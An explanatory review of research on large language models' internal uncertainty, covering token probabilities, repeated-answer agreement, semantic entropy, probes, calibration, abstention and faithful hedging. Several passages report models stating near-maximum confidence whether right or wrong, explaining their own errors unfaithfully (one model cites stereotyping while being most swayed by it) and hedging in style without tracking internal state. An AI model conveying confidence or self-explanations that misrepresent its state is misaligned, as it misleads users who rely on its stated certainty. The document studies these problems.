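# Showing a Language Model's Internal Uncertainty in the Explanations Its Users Read

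## From a model's internal doubt to the text a user reads

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use one to answer users' questions, usually with a few sentences that explain or support the answer. Those sentences are the answer's *justification*, whether or not they describe how the model produced the answer. Models make mistakes, and there are often signs of a coming mistake inside the model or in how its answers differ when someone repeats a question. These signs amount to the model's *internal uncertainty*, meaning how unsettled it is about an answer. Users rarely see any of them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people have only the model's language to go on when they judge how sure it is.

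Researchers have tried to express a model's internal doubt in its text, for instance as a percentage or as a *hedge*, a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" that weakens a claim. Each attempt raises two questions: does the doubt in the text match the doubt inside the model, and does it help readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

### How a model produces an answer

Models process text in *tokens*, units that may be a word or a fragment of one. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing people without technical training what goes on inside a model. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer refines the vector and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector at one layer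 and one position in the text is a *hidden state*. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers, so it has at least 126 hidden states for every token of a conversation.

From the last layer's state the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature. Lowering the temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and raising it spreads the probability out. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called *sampling*. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Each run uses only the text so far and the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training.

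Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the next token is "Canberra" with probability 0.6, "Sydney" with probability 0.3 and something else with probability 0.1. Over ten tries, about six replies will name Canberra and three will name Sydney. The interface shows only the sampled token, not the probabilities, so an answer with probability 0.6 looks as certain as one with probability 0.99.

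The same question can get different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the sums because of rounding. A difference that small can change a token only when two candidates are almost equally probable, but a single changed token can change the rest of the answer.

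### Why a wrong answer can come with a good justification

A language model produces true and false sentences the same way, by predicting likely text. When a chatbot without web access cites a court case, it predicts the citation without looking anything up, whether or not the case exists. An explanation that the user requests afterwards is also newly generated text, not a record of the earlier computation, as Lincroft and colleagues put it in a quiz for their participants.

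In one experiment with exam problems, the form of a model's explanation revealed little about whether its answer was correct. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each in a clean version and in a version with an irrelevant passage added. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the added passage cut the share of correct final answers from 62% to 49%. Yet the share of responses whose final answer followed from the stated reasoning barely changed, from 86% to 85%, and more than nine in ten responses contained an explanation in either case. Another model graded the responses, which calls for some caution, though a second judge agreed with it on 97.6% of a large sample. Most of the damage was to the content of the reasoning, so a reader who checks only whether the answer follows from the reasoning would accept most of these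 wrong answers.

Self-criticism is no more reliable a guide. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write? (2026)*, six leading models tried to identify a text by a teenage author. The researchers then told them the correct answer and asked them to explain their error. One model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions, far more often than any other, yet its judgments were also the most influenced by the stereotype.

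### Four sources of a doubt signal

*Token probabilities* are the most direct source. A researcher takes the probability of each token in the answer, $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$, and combines them, often as a geometric mean, so that a long answer does not score low merely for being long. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty? (2025)* gives the formula:

$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln \ell_i\right)$$

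If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, its score is their geometric mean, 0.6. But these probabilities apply to specific wordings. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, that "Paris" and "It's Paris" compete for probability even though they mean the same thing.

With *repeated answers*, the researcher samples $n$ answers from the model. *Self-consistency* is the fraction that match the most common answer, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the answers by meaning and measuring how widely they are spread across the groups.

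A model's *hidden states* may contain information about likely errors that does not appear in its output. To extract this information, researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and returns, for example, the chance that the answer is correct.

The remaining source is *the model's own assessment*, which comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when it is shown a question with its own proposed answer and asked whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. This probability comes from the distribution over tokens, so users see it only if somebody builds a display for it. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. It improved when the prompt contained examples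 and, on short-answer tasks, when the model could compare several of its own samples. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

*Stated confidence* is the confidence that a model expresses in its output, as a number or in words. In "Confidence: 80%", the 80 is a token like any other. *ConfTuner (2025)*, which presents a training method, describes how a model generates this number. The model assigns a score to each of the number tokens 0 to 100, the softmax turns those scores into probabilities, and the software prints one of the tokens. A model can therefore write "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin", an example from the quiz by Lincroft and colleagues, without a separate check of the 99.

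The confidence number a model states can draw on real information about its answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, intervened on hidden states and found that the model forms an assessment of the answer while producing it. The model holds this assessment at the position just after the answer and uses it when it states its confidence. The assessment also accounted for differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not explain. How much of this information reaches the text is a separate question.

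The sources of uncertainty estimates differ in the access and computation they need. According to Lin and colleagues, stated confidence and repeated answers need only the model's text, so they work on closed commercial models. A confidence statement takes almost no extra computation, whereas sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much as sampling one. P(True) and the other probability scores need access to the token probabilities. Probes take little computation to run but need the hidden states, which many deployed systems do not expose.

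### Calibration and discrimination

All of these methods can yield a confidence score between 0 and 1, and there are two ways for such a score to be good. It has good *calibration* if confidence matches the share of correct answers: of all answers with a score of 0.8, 80% are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and computes

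$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Zero is perfect. The result depends somewhat on the bins. Steyvers and colleagues use bins of equal width and Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Lin and colleagues warn that choices like these can change which method comes out ahead.

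*Discrimination* is how well the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Its measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In plainer terms, it is the probability that a correct answer, picked at random, has a higher score than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}} \sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}} \left[\mathbf{1}(c_i > c_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(c_i = c_j)\right]$$

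$N_{+}$ is the number of correct answers, with scores $c_i$, and $N_{-}$ is the number of incorrect answers, with scores $c_j$. The function $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Now suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them right, and attaches "60% sure" to every one. All ten fall into a single bin with an average confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.6, so the ECE is zero. All 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same case to argue that good calibration is not enough. A user who reads "60% sure" under every answer learns how often the model is right on average,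 but not which answers are more likely to be right.

A model that attaches 90% to its six right answers and 80% to its four wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, because every right answer gets a higher number than every wrong one. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, which is very poor. It is still a much better model to have than one that always gives 60%. A user who notices the pattern can accept the 90s and reject the 80s, and an engineer with enough past answers can remap the numbers to match how often the answers are right. Remapping does nothing for the model that always gives 60%, because it has only one value to remap.

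Poor calibration can sometimes be corrected with a simple fix. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on human feedback looked badly calibrated, and that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. Discrimination, or how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, is harder to improve. Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for realistic factual questions and found that they clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. At an AUROC of 0.75, the wrong answer scores higher in about a quarter of pairs made up of one right and one wrong answer.

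### Three places where doubt can be lost

A model's doubt helps users only if some signal reflects the error, the text expresses that signal, and the reader acts on the text. A failure at an early step limits the later ones, so careful phrasing cannot convey doubt about an error that no signal reflects.

**The signal may not track error.** Yona and colleagues point to factual errors that models make with high internal confidence. *Consistent errors*, wrong answers that a model repeats in nearly every sample, are especially awkward because self-consistency rates them as safe. There is a hint of this in Akimitsu's test on the exam problems, where the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy and made answers slightly more repeatable among the five models that had no reasoning mode. Those runs were at temperature zero, where answers vary less anyway, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem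 is under ordinary sampling.

**Stated confidence may not match internal uncertainty.** *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence (2026)* cites measurements on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for a percentage, these models gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Probes on the same questions reached an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, while stated confidence stayed near chance, so the hidden states held a modest amount of information that the text left out. Yona and colleagues use the term *faithful uncertainty* for answers that express as much confidence as the model's internal uncertainty warrants. Good calibration does not guarantee this, because stated confidence can be right on average over many answers and still misrepresent the model's internal state on a particular one.

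**Readers may not act on the uncertainty a model expresses.** *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations (2026)* reports a user study in which participants could not check the solutions. Both reasoning traces and explanations written after the fact made them more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the hedge matched the model's confidence, participants became better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them lacked the expertise to act on the warning. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

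## Theoretical arguments: what an honest statement of doubt can promise

Yona and colleagues made the fullest case for writing doubt into answers in a position paper of May 2026. It concerns factual questions with one clear answer, put to a model that cannot look anything up. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones only partly.
2. A model that withholds every doubtful answer therefore withholds many right ones too.
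3. Developers are often unwilling to accept that loss, so their models answer anyway and sound sure.
4. A model could instead give the doubtful answer and say how doubtful it is.
5. For this the text has to match only the model's internal state, which is easier than matching the world.

They conclude that models should learn as many facts as possible and state whatever doubt remains.

### How well confidence separates right from wrong

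The published AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.85 come from different settings. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, GPT-4 scored no higher than 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Of these tasks, biographies are the closest to the rare facts that Yona and colleagues care about most.

Other measurements from 2026 mostly agree. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), semantic entropy scores between 0.72 and 0.84 on five sets of questions. Medical questions are harder, with scores of 0.61 to 0.70 across the methods in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) is the exception, reporting up to 0.91 on the trivia set TriviaQA. Trivia questions tend to be about well-known things, so the upper end of the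 range looks too low for easy questions and about right for hard ones.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why the separation is only partial. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" appear together so often in training data that a model may name Chicago as Obama's birthplace, through the same process it uses to recall a true fact. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant that the model was relying on associations with the name. For LLaMA-3-8B, detection methods separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without such an association.

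The hard-to-detect errors made up 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's mistakes overall but nearly 30% of its mistakes about the most popular subjects, which are presumably the ones users ask about most. LLaMA-3-8B is small and old, so the shares may differ in current models.

Yona and colleagues also cite proofs that no model can get every fact right. These proofs matter less to the argument, since a model that detected every gap in its knowledge could decline to answer where it had one.

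### What abstention costs

When a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers, it can only give them all or withhold them all, and withholding them discards the six in ten that are right.

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to measure the "utility tax", the share of right answers lost when low-confidence answers are discarded. Right answers got somewhat higher confidence scores than wrong ones, but the scores overlapped enough to give an AUROC of 0.71. Even after a correction made the calibration nearly perfect, a cut-off that lowered the error rate from 25% to 5% discarded 52% of the right answers. The loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

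The 5% is the share of all questions, including those the model declines, that it answers wrongly, so the error rate among the answers a user sees is higher. Out of 1,000 questions, the simulated model would get 750 right and 250 wrong if it answered everything. With the cut-off, it gives about 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and withholds 590 answers, 390 of which would have been right. Of the 410 answers the user sees, 12% are wrong.

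Research on abstention usually reports the share of errors among the answers given, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) calls selective risk. To reduce it to 5%, the model would have to withhold far more answers. With the simulation's score distributions, it could give only about 21 answers per 1,000, 20 of them right. This extreme result depends on the shape of the two simulated curves at the highest scores, and a real model's curves will differ, but the 52% clearly applies to the milder target.

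Real models showed a similar trade-off on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models rarely declined and made many errors, while the cautious ones withheld right answers. No model combined high accuracy with few errors, but newer models are starting to. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the lowest of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right. It also leads the benchmark's overall ranking in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, although Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. The firm defines its hallucination rate differently from Yona and colleagues, and a low rate does not measure how many right answers a model withheld. Still, the trade-off looks less severe than it did in the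 older results.

Grading also pushes models to answer, because a guess never scores worse than "I don't know" on a test that rewards only accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the usual training objectives lead to some errors even when the training data contain no errors.

An alternative to hedging is to state the stakes in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a rule under which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. A user with a lot to lose could set $t$ at 0.9. But the model needs a usable estimate of its chance of being right, so the problem of discrimination remains. In earlier studies, such thresholds and penalties also changed models' behaviour only partly.

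### How to score faithful uncertainty

The formal definition comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* It compares two numbers for each claim in a response. The first is the model's confidence in the claim $A$. The researcher puts the same question to the model $M$ another $k$ times, collects the claims $A_1, \dots, A_k$ and computes the share that do not contradict $A$:

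$$\mathrm{conf}_M(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

The method used 20 extra answers per question and another model to check for contradictions. Contradiction is a looser test than difference in meaning. "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" do not mean the same thing, but both can be true of Obama's birthplace, so a model that alternates between them still counts as confident.

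The other number is *decisiveness*, the probability that a reader would give the claim after seeing only the question $Q$ and the response $R$:

$$\mathrm{dec}(A; R, Q) = \Pr[A \text{ is true} \mid R, Q]$$

A language model estimates this too, and its estimates generally agree with a survey of how likely people take phrases such as "highly likely" to be. The faithfulness score is one minus the average gap between the two numbers over all the claims $\mathcal{A}(R)$ in the response:

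$$\mathrm{faithfulness}_M(R; Q) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(R)|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}(R)}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A; R, Q) - \mathrm{conf}_M(A)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model says that a film came out in 1962. Of ten further samples, six agree and four name another year, so its confidence is 0.6. The score depends on how closely the certainty readers perceive matches that confidence, not on when the film actually came out. If the model writes "The film came out in 1962", readers take the claim as certain, and the score is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. If it writes "I think it was 1962, but I'm not certain" and readers take that as 65%, the score is 1 − |0.65 − 0.6| = 0.95. If it writes "I really don't know, possibly 1962" and readers take that as 20%, the score is again 0.6, because too much doubt lowers it as much as too little.

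Averaging this score can hide overstatement. A response with ten claims still scores 0.96 if one claim is badly overstated, with a gap of 0.4, and the other nine have no gap. A model with an average confidence of 0.8 can also score 0.8 by stating everything without hedging. To correct for this second problem, Yona, Aharoni and Geva average the score evenly across all levels of confidence from 0 to 1, which lowers the score of a model that never hedges to 0.5.

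*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) treats 0.5 as the baseline score for any wording unrelated to the model's confidence. That is correct for flat assertion, but other wording can score higher. If a model attaches the same hedge to every answer, readers take that hedge to mean 50%, and the model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between stated and actual confidence is 0.25 and the score is 0.75. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, so a model could beat them with a hedge that gives users no information about any particular answer. A good score therefore means little unless the decisiveness of the wording also rises and falls with the model's confidence.

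### Faithful answers can still be wrong

Yona, Aharoni and Geva imagine a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy channels and is very confident about it. If the model repeats the claim in every sample, its confidence is 1, and stating the claim without a hedge gets a perfect faithfulness score. A calibrated model might have to hedge the same claim heavily, which would misrepresent its internal state. They count this in favour of faithfulness, because a truthful model should convey its internal state. But the unfaithful hedge would be more useful to a user who wants to know whether the claim is true.

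This is the most serious objection to the proposal, and Yona and colleagues concede most of it. They call confident errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so honest mistakes still count as hallucinations even though hedged errors do not. The errors that Cheang and colleagues traced to strong associations are likely examples of honest mistakes, as are consistent errors.

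When errors do come with doubt, hedging can give the user more right answers than abstention, but also more wrong ones. Suppose the model answers all 1,000 simulated questions, stating the answers above the cut-off flatly and hedging the rest. The user gets the same flat answers as with abstention, 360 right and 50 wrong, plus 390 right and 200 wrong answers that each carry a hedge.

This approach passes the trade-off between trust and usefulness to the user, though Yona and colleagues write that it "dissolves." The user must decide which of the 590 hedged answers to accept when about two in three are right, and the hedge separates right from wrong no better than the model's own confidence does. A user who can check a date in a minute gains a lot from a hedged guess, but one who cannot check is in much the same position as the participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, most of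 whom lacked the expertise to act on a warning.

### Is the target really inside the model?

According to Yona and colleagues, a model with a confidence of 0.6 only has to detect that value and choose words that fit it. It does not have to determine whether 0.6 matches the truth. The information it needs is already in the system, so better training could in principle solve the problem.

*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers can often check a model's responses against one another without an outside source of truth, whereas calibration requires somebody to mark the answers right or wrong. To train faithful hedging, a developer can therefore sample the model repeatedly and use the agreement rate as the target, even for questions that nobody can answer. But training changes what the model knows, so a hedge that was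 faithful earlier in training may not be faithful later. The paper also warns that models can satisfy consistency tests in useless ways. A model could become perfectly faithful by giving vague answers, such as "some time in the twentieth century", which rarely contradict one another.

A harder question is which internal state the words should match. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated confidence for the same reasoning texts from token probabilities, from hidden states combined with those probabilities, and from repeated sampling. A text's decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but only 0.10 with the sampling estimate. The same text can thus look fairly faithful or hardly faithful depending on the estimate, and the researchers suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal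 to put into words. Noise in the estimates could explain some of the disagreement, and long reasoning texts are harder to score than short answers.

The sampling-based target also depends on temperature, a software setting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), agreement between a model's answers fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, while the model's average stated confidence stayed near 50%. That average therefore understated the model's internal confidence at the lowest temperature and overstated it at the highest.

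A model's stated confidence may faithfully reflect something other than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then asked them in a separate step whether to submit the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Confidence ratings in words predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with a median difference of 0.13 in AUROC across eight combinations of model and dataset. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02. The ratings in words seem to reflect the model's commitment to its answer, which is also an internal state, but not the one in the formal definition.

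A developer who picks one measure of uncertainty and fixes the temperature has a target that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Calling that number the model's own doubt would overstate what it shows, because another measure or temperature could give a different number.

### Other objections and the replies to them

**Users may prefer decisive answers.** Constant hedging slows people down and can look like incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal excludes creative work and that a hedge can be local, attached to a single date or line of code in a long response. These limits make hedges less of a nuisance, but the commercial problem remains. Their argument assumes that developers avoid abstention because they want their models to be useful. If users find hedged answers less useful, developers will have the same reason to avoid hedging.

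Better probes may yet show that models represent which statements are true, if current tools are too crude to detect it. Yona and colleagues doubt that any such representation covers the whole range of rare facts, and point out that training models to confess their errors has not worked for factual ones. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, provide some support for this doubt. They first combined all the information about likely errors in a model's output, then added its hidden states. Adding the hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. These results apply to today's methods, and a better probe could still appear. Hedging would still be useful then, because a model would need words to express what the probe found.

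**A single number cannot show why a model is unsure.** The question may be ambiguous, or the model may not know the answer. A user who reads "It depends which film you mean" can clarify the question, while one who reads "I don't recall the year" needs another source. If readers take both statements to mean 50% confidence, the faithfulness score doesn't distinguish them. Some questions have no answer at all, and *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) criticises the common practice of using the same uncertainty score to detect both unanswerable questions and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues accept the objection and list tracing the source of doubt as an open problem.

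**A model may learn the style of hedging without detecting its own internal state.** It could, for instance, hedge whenever a question contains a rare name. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this plausible by describing a model whose mechanism for recognising a name appeared to be separate from the one that retrieves facts about it. If hedging depends on recognition, the model would not hedge when it recognises a name but cannot retrieve the fact.

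Gani and colleagues found a case where a model's wording became more cautious but its internal confidence did not fall. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on long reasoning texts. On graduate-level science questions, the trained version's wording was less decisive (0.46, down from 0.80), but its confidence, measured by token probabilities, was slightly higher (0.79, up from 0.74). Its faithfulness, averaged across confidence levels, dropped from 0.80 to 0.60.

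Yona and colleagues raise this risk and call for causal tests, such as changing a model's internal state directly and checking whether its wording changes too. Hedging whenever a name is rare might still help readers, because models make more mistakes on obscure subjects. But readers would see warnings on obscure facts that the model reliably gets right and none on its errors about famous people.

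## Measurements on models: disagreement among repeated answers

The faithfulness score in the previous section estimates a model's confidence from repeated answers to the same question. Researchers had already used repeated answers, first to get better answers and then to find wrong ones.

### Voting on the answer

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency voting in 2022 for multi-step reasoning problems. The method samples several solutions at a temperature above zero, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

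Voting can work even when a model is usually wrong, if its wrong answers vary enough. If 30% of the samples contain the right answer and the other 70% are spread over many wrong ones, the right answer still wins. But if 40% of the samples share one wrong answer, that answer wins, and taking more samples makes this more certain. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one small model and 66% for another.

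Researchers also began using the most common answer's share of the samples as a measure of confidence. Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) called the optimistic view of this measure the "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness" hypothesis in *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Voting is easy when the answers are numbers or option letters, which software can compare exactly. For answers in free text, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a procedure with three steps:

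1. Sample ten answers at temperature 1. One more answer, at temperature 0.1, is the one under test.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Another language model judges whether one answer implies the other, given the question, and two answers belong together if the implication holds in both directions. An answer that fits no existing group starts a new one.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$:

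$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

This version only counts answers. The full version weights each answer by its token probabilities, and the two performed about equally well.

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times, with six votes for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne. Then

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, 2.30. Self-consistency is 0.6 here, and it would still be 0.6 if the four other answers named four different cities. Entropy would rise to 1.23, because it takes the whole spread into account.

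The entropy score measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is true. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, whether they all name Canberra or all name Sydney. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only *confabulations*, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for instance, a model sometimes gave the correct KRAS G12C and sometimes KRAS G12D. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that a model learned from false training data.

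Entropy computed after grouping answers by meaning had an average AUROC of 0.79 on models from 2023 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On the same questions, entropy without grouping reached 0.69, P(True) 0.70 and a simple probe 0.69, so grouping by meaning accounted for most of the advantage.

### Checking single sentences in a long text

Two sampled biographies with thirty facts each are unlikely to match as a whole, so SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, scores each sentence separately. It samples several more responses to the same prompt and measures how well they support each sentence in the original. If the original gives a birth year of 1931 and the samples give 1928, 1934 and 1940, that sentence gets a poor score.

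The simplest way to measure how well the samples support a sentence is to count how often its words appear in them, since a word that rarely appears is suspicious. *SelfCheck-Eval* also counts words with very similar meanings. Counting words takes little compute but can miss a contradiction, because "She won the election" and "She never won the election" differ by only one word. Other versions use a model to check whether the samples contradict the sentence.

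A model that rewrites a sentence may change the subject, for example from a person's family to their job, so Farquhar and colleagues compared answers to specific questions instead. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the entropy of the answers, averaged over its questions. These scores separated true claims from false ones better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true. The test was small, but a score for each claim would show which claims to hedge.

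### How well disagreement finds errors in newer models

Repeated answers usually reveal more about a model's uncertainty than its stated confidence does. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* tested both on GPT-4o. On school maths, self-consistency over ten samples had an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.66 for stated confidence. On questions people typed into Google, the gap was much smaller, 0.69 against 0.64.

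Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a larger gap for agents, which are models that search for and retrieve documents before they answer. Each of four models attempted 200 questions ten times. The best measure of disagreement for each model had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.78. In a comparison on half of the questions, stated confidence performed close to chance for all three models tested.

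Voting improved these agents' results by at most two percentage points. Answering only when three runs agreed was more useful. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B then got 87–88% of their answers right, up from 74–82%, but they answered only 54–62% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Its failures showed up in the number of different action sequences it took, which a comparison of final answers misses.

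A score may have a good AUROC only because it identifies hard questions. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) got a strong result for semantic entropy on artificial arithmetic problems, but then found that a rule based on the number of digits and operations did just as well. On GSM8K, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.87 and clearly beat a measure of difficulty based on the reference solutions, so it carried extra information there. Few studies include such a control, and without one, a warning based on the score may only show readers that the question looks hard.

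Agreement among repeated answers is least informative for models whose answers nearly always agree. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), members of a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often and was wrong in 36% of those cases. A small check on Anthropic's models showed a similar pattern, with high-agreement answers wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% of the time for the less consistent Sonnet 4.6. Some of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would inflate all of these error rates.

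Disagreement among answers is a better warning of error on easier questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sampled five answers to each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and a vote among the five answers corrected 18 of them. The five answers differed on about 75 questions, so a warning on those would have caught at least 18 of the 28 errors. The paper concludes that leading models repeat their errors, so voting cannot fix them, but this fits the ten or so errors left after the vote better than it fits the errors a user would have seen in a single answer.

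Reasoning modes, in which a model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, may make the remaining errors harder to spot, because repeated wrong answers agree more often, as correct ones tend to. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with the mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of maths problems. The models also made far fewer errors, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

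### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer every time. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer counted as a consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same. This test is strict, but it doesn't prove that the model never gives another answer. If each sample has a 95% chance of matching the wrong answer, all 15 will match it 46% of the time.

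The researchers counted such errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples. Consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common, so they made up a growing share of the total.

How common consistent wrong answers are depends on the questions and the definition. Mehta counted wrong answers from agents that took at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, and found them on 5.5% to 10% of questions. They made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors but 25% of Llama's. Ding found that, on 28% of GPQA Diamond questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer in every participant's runs.

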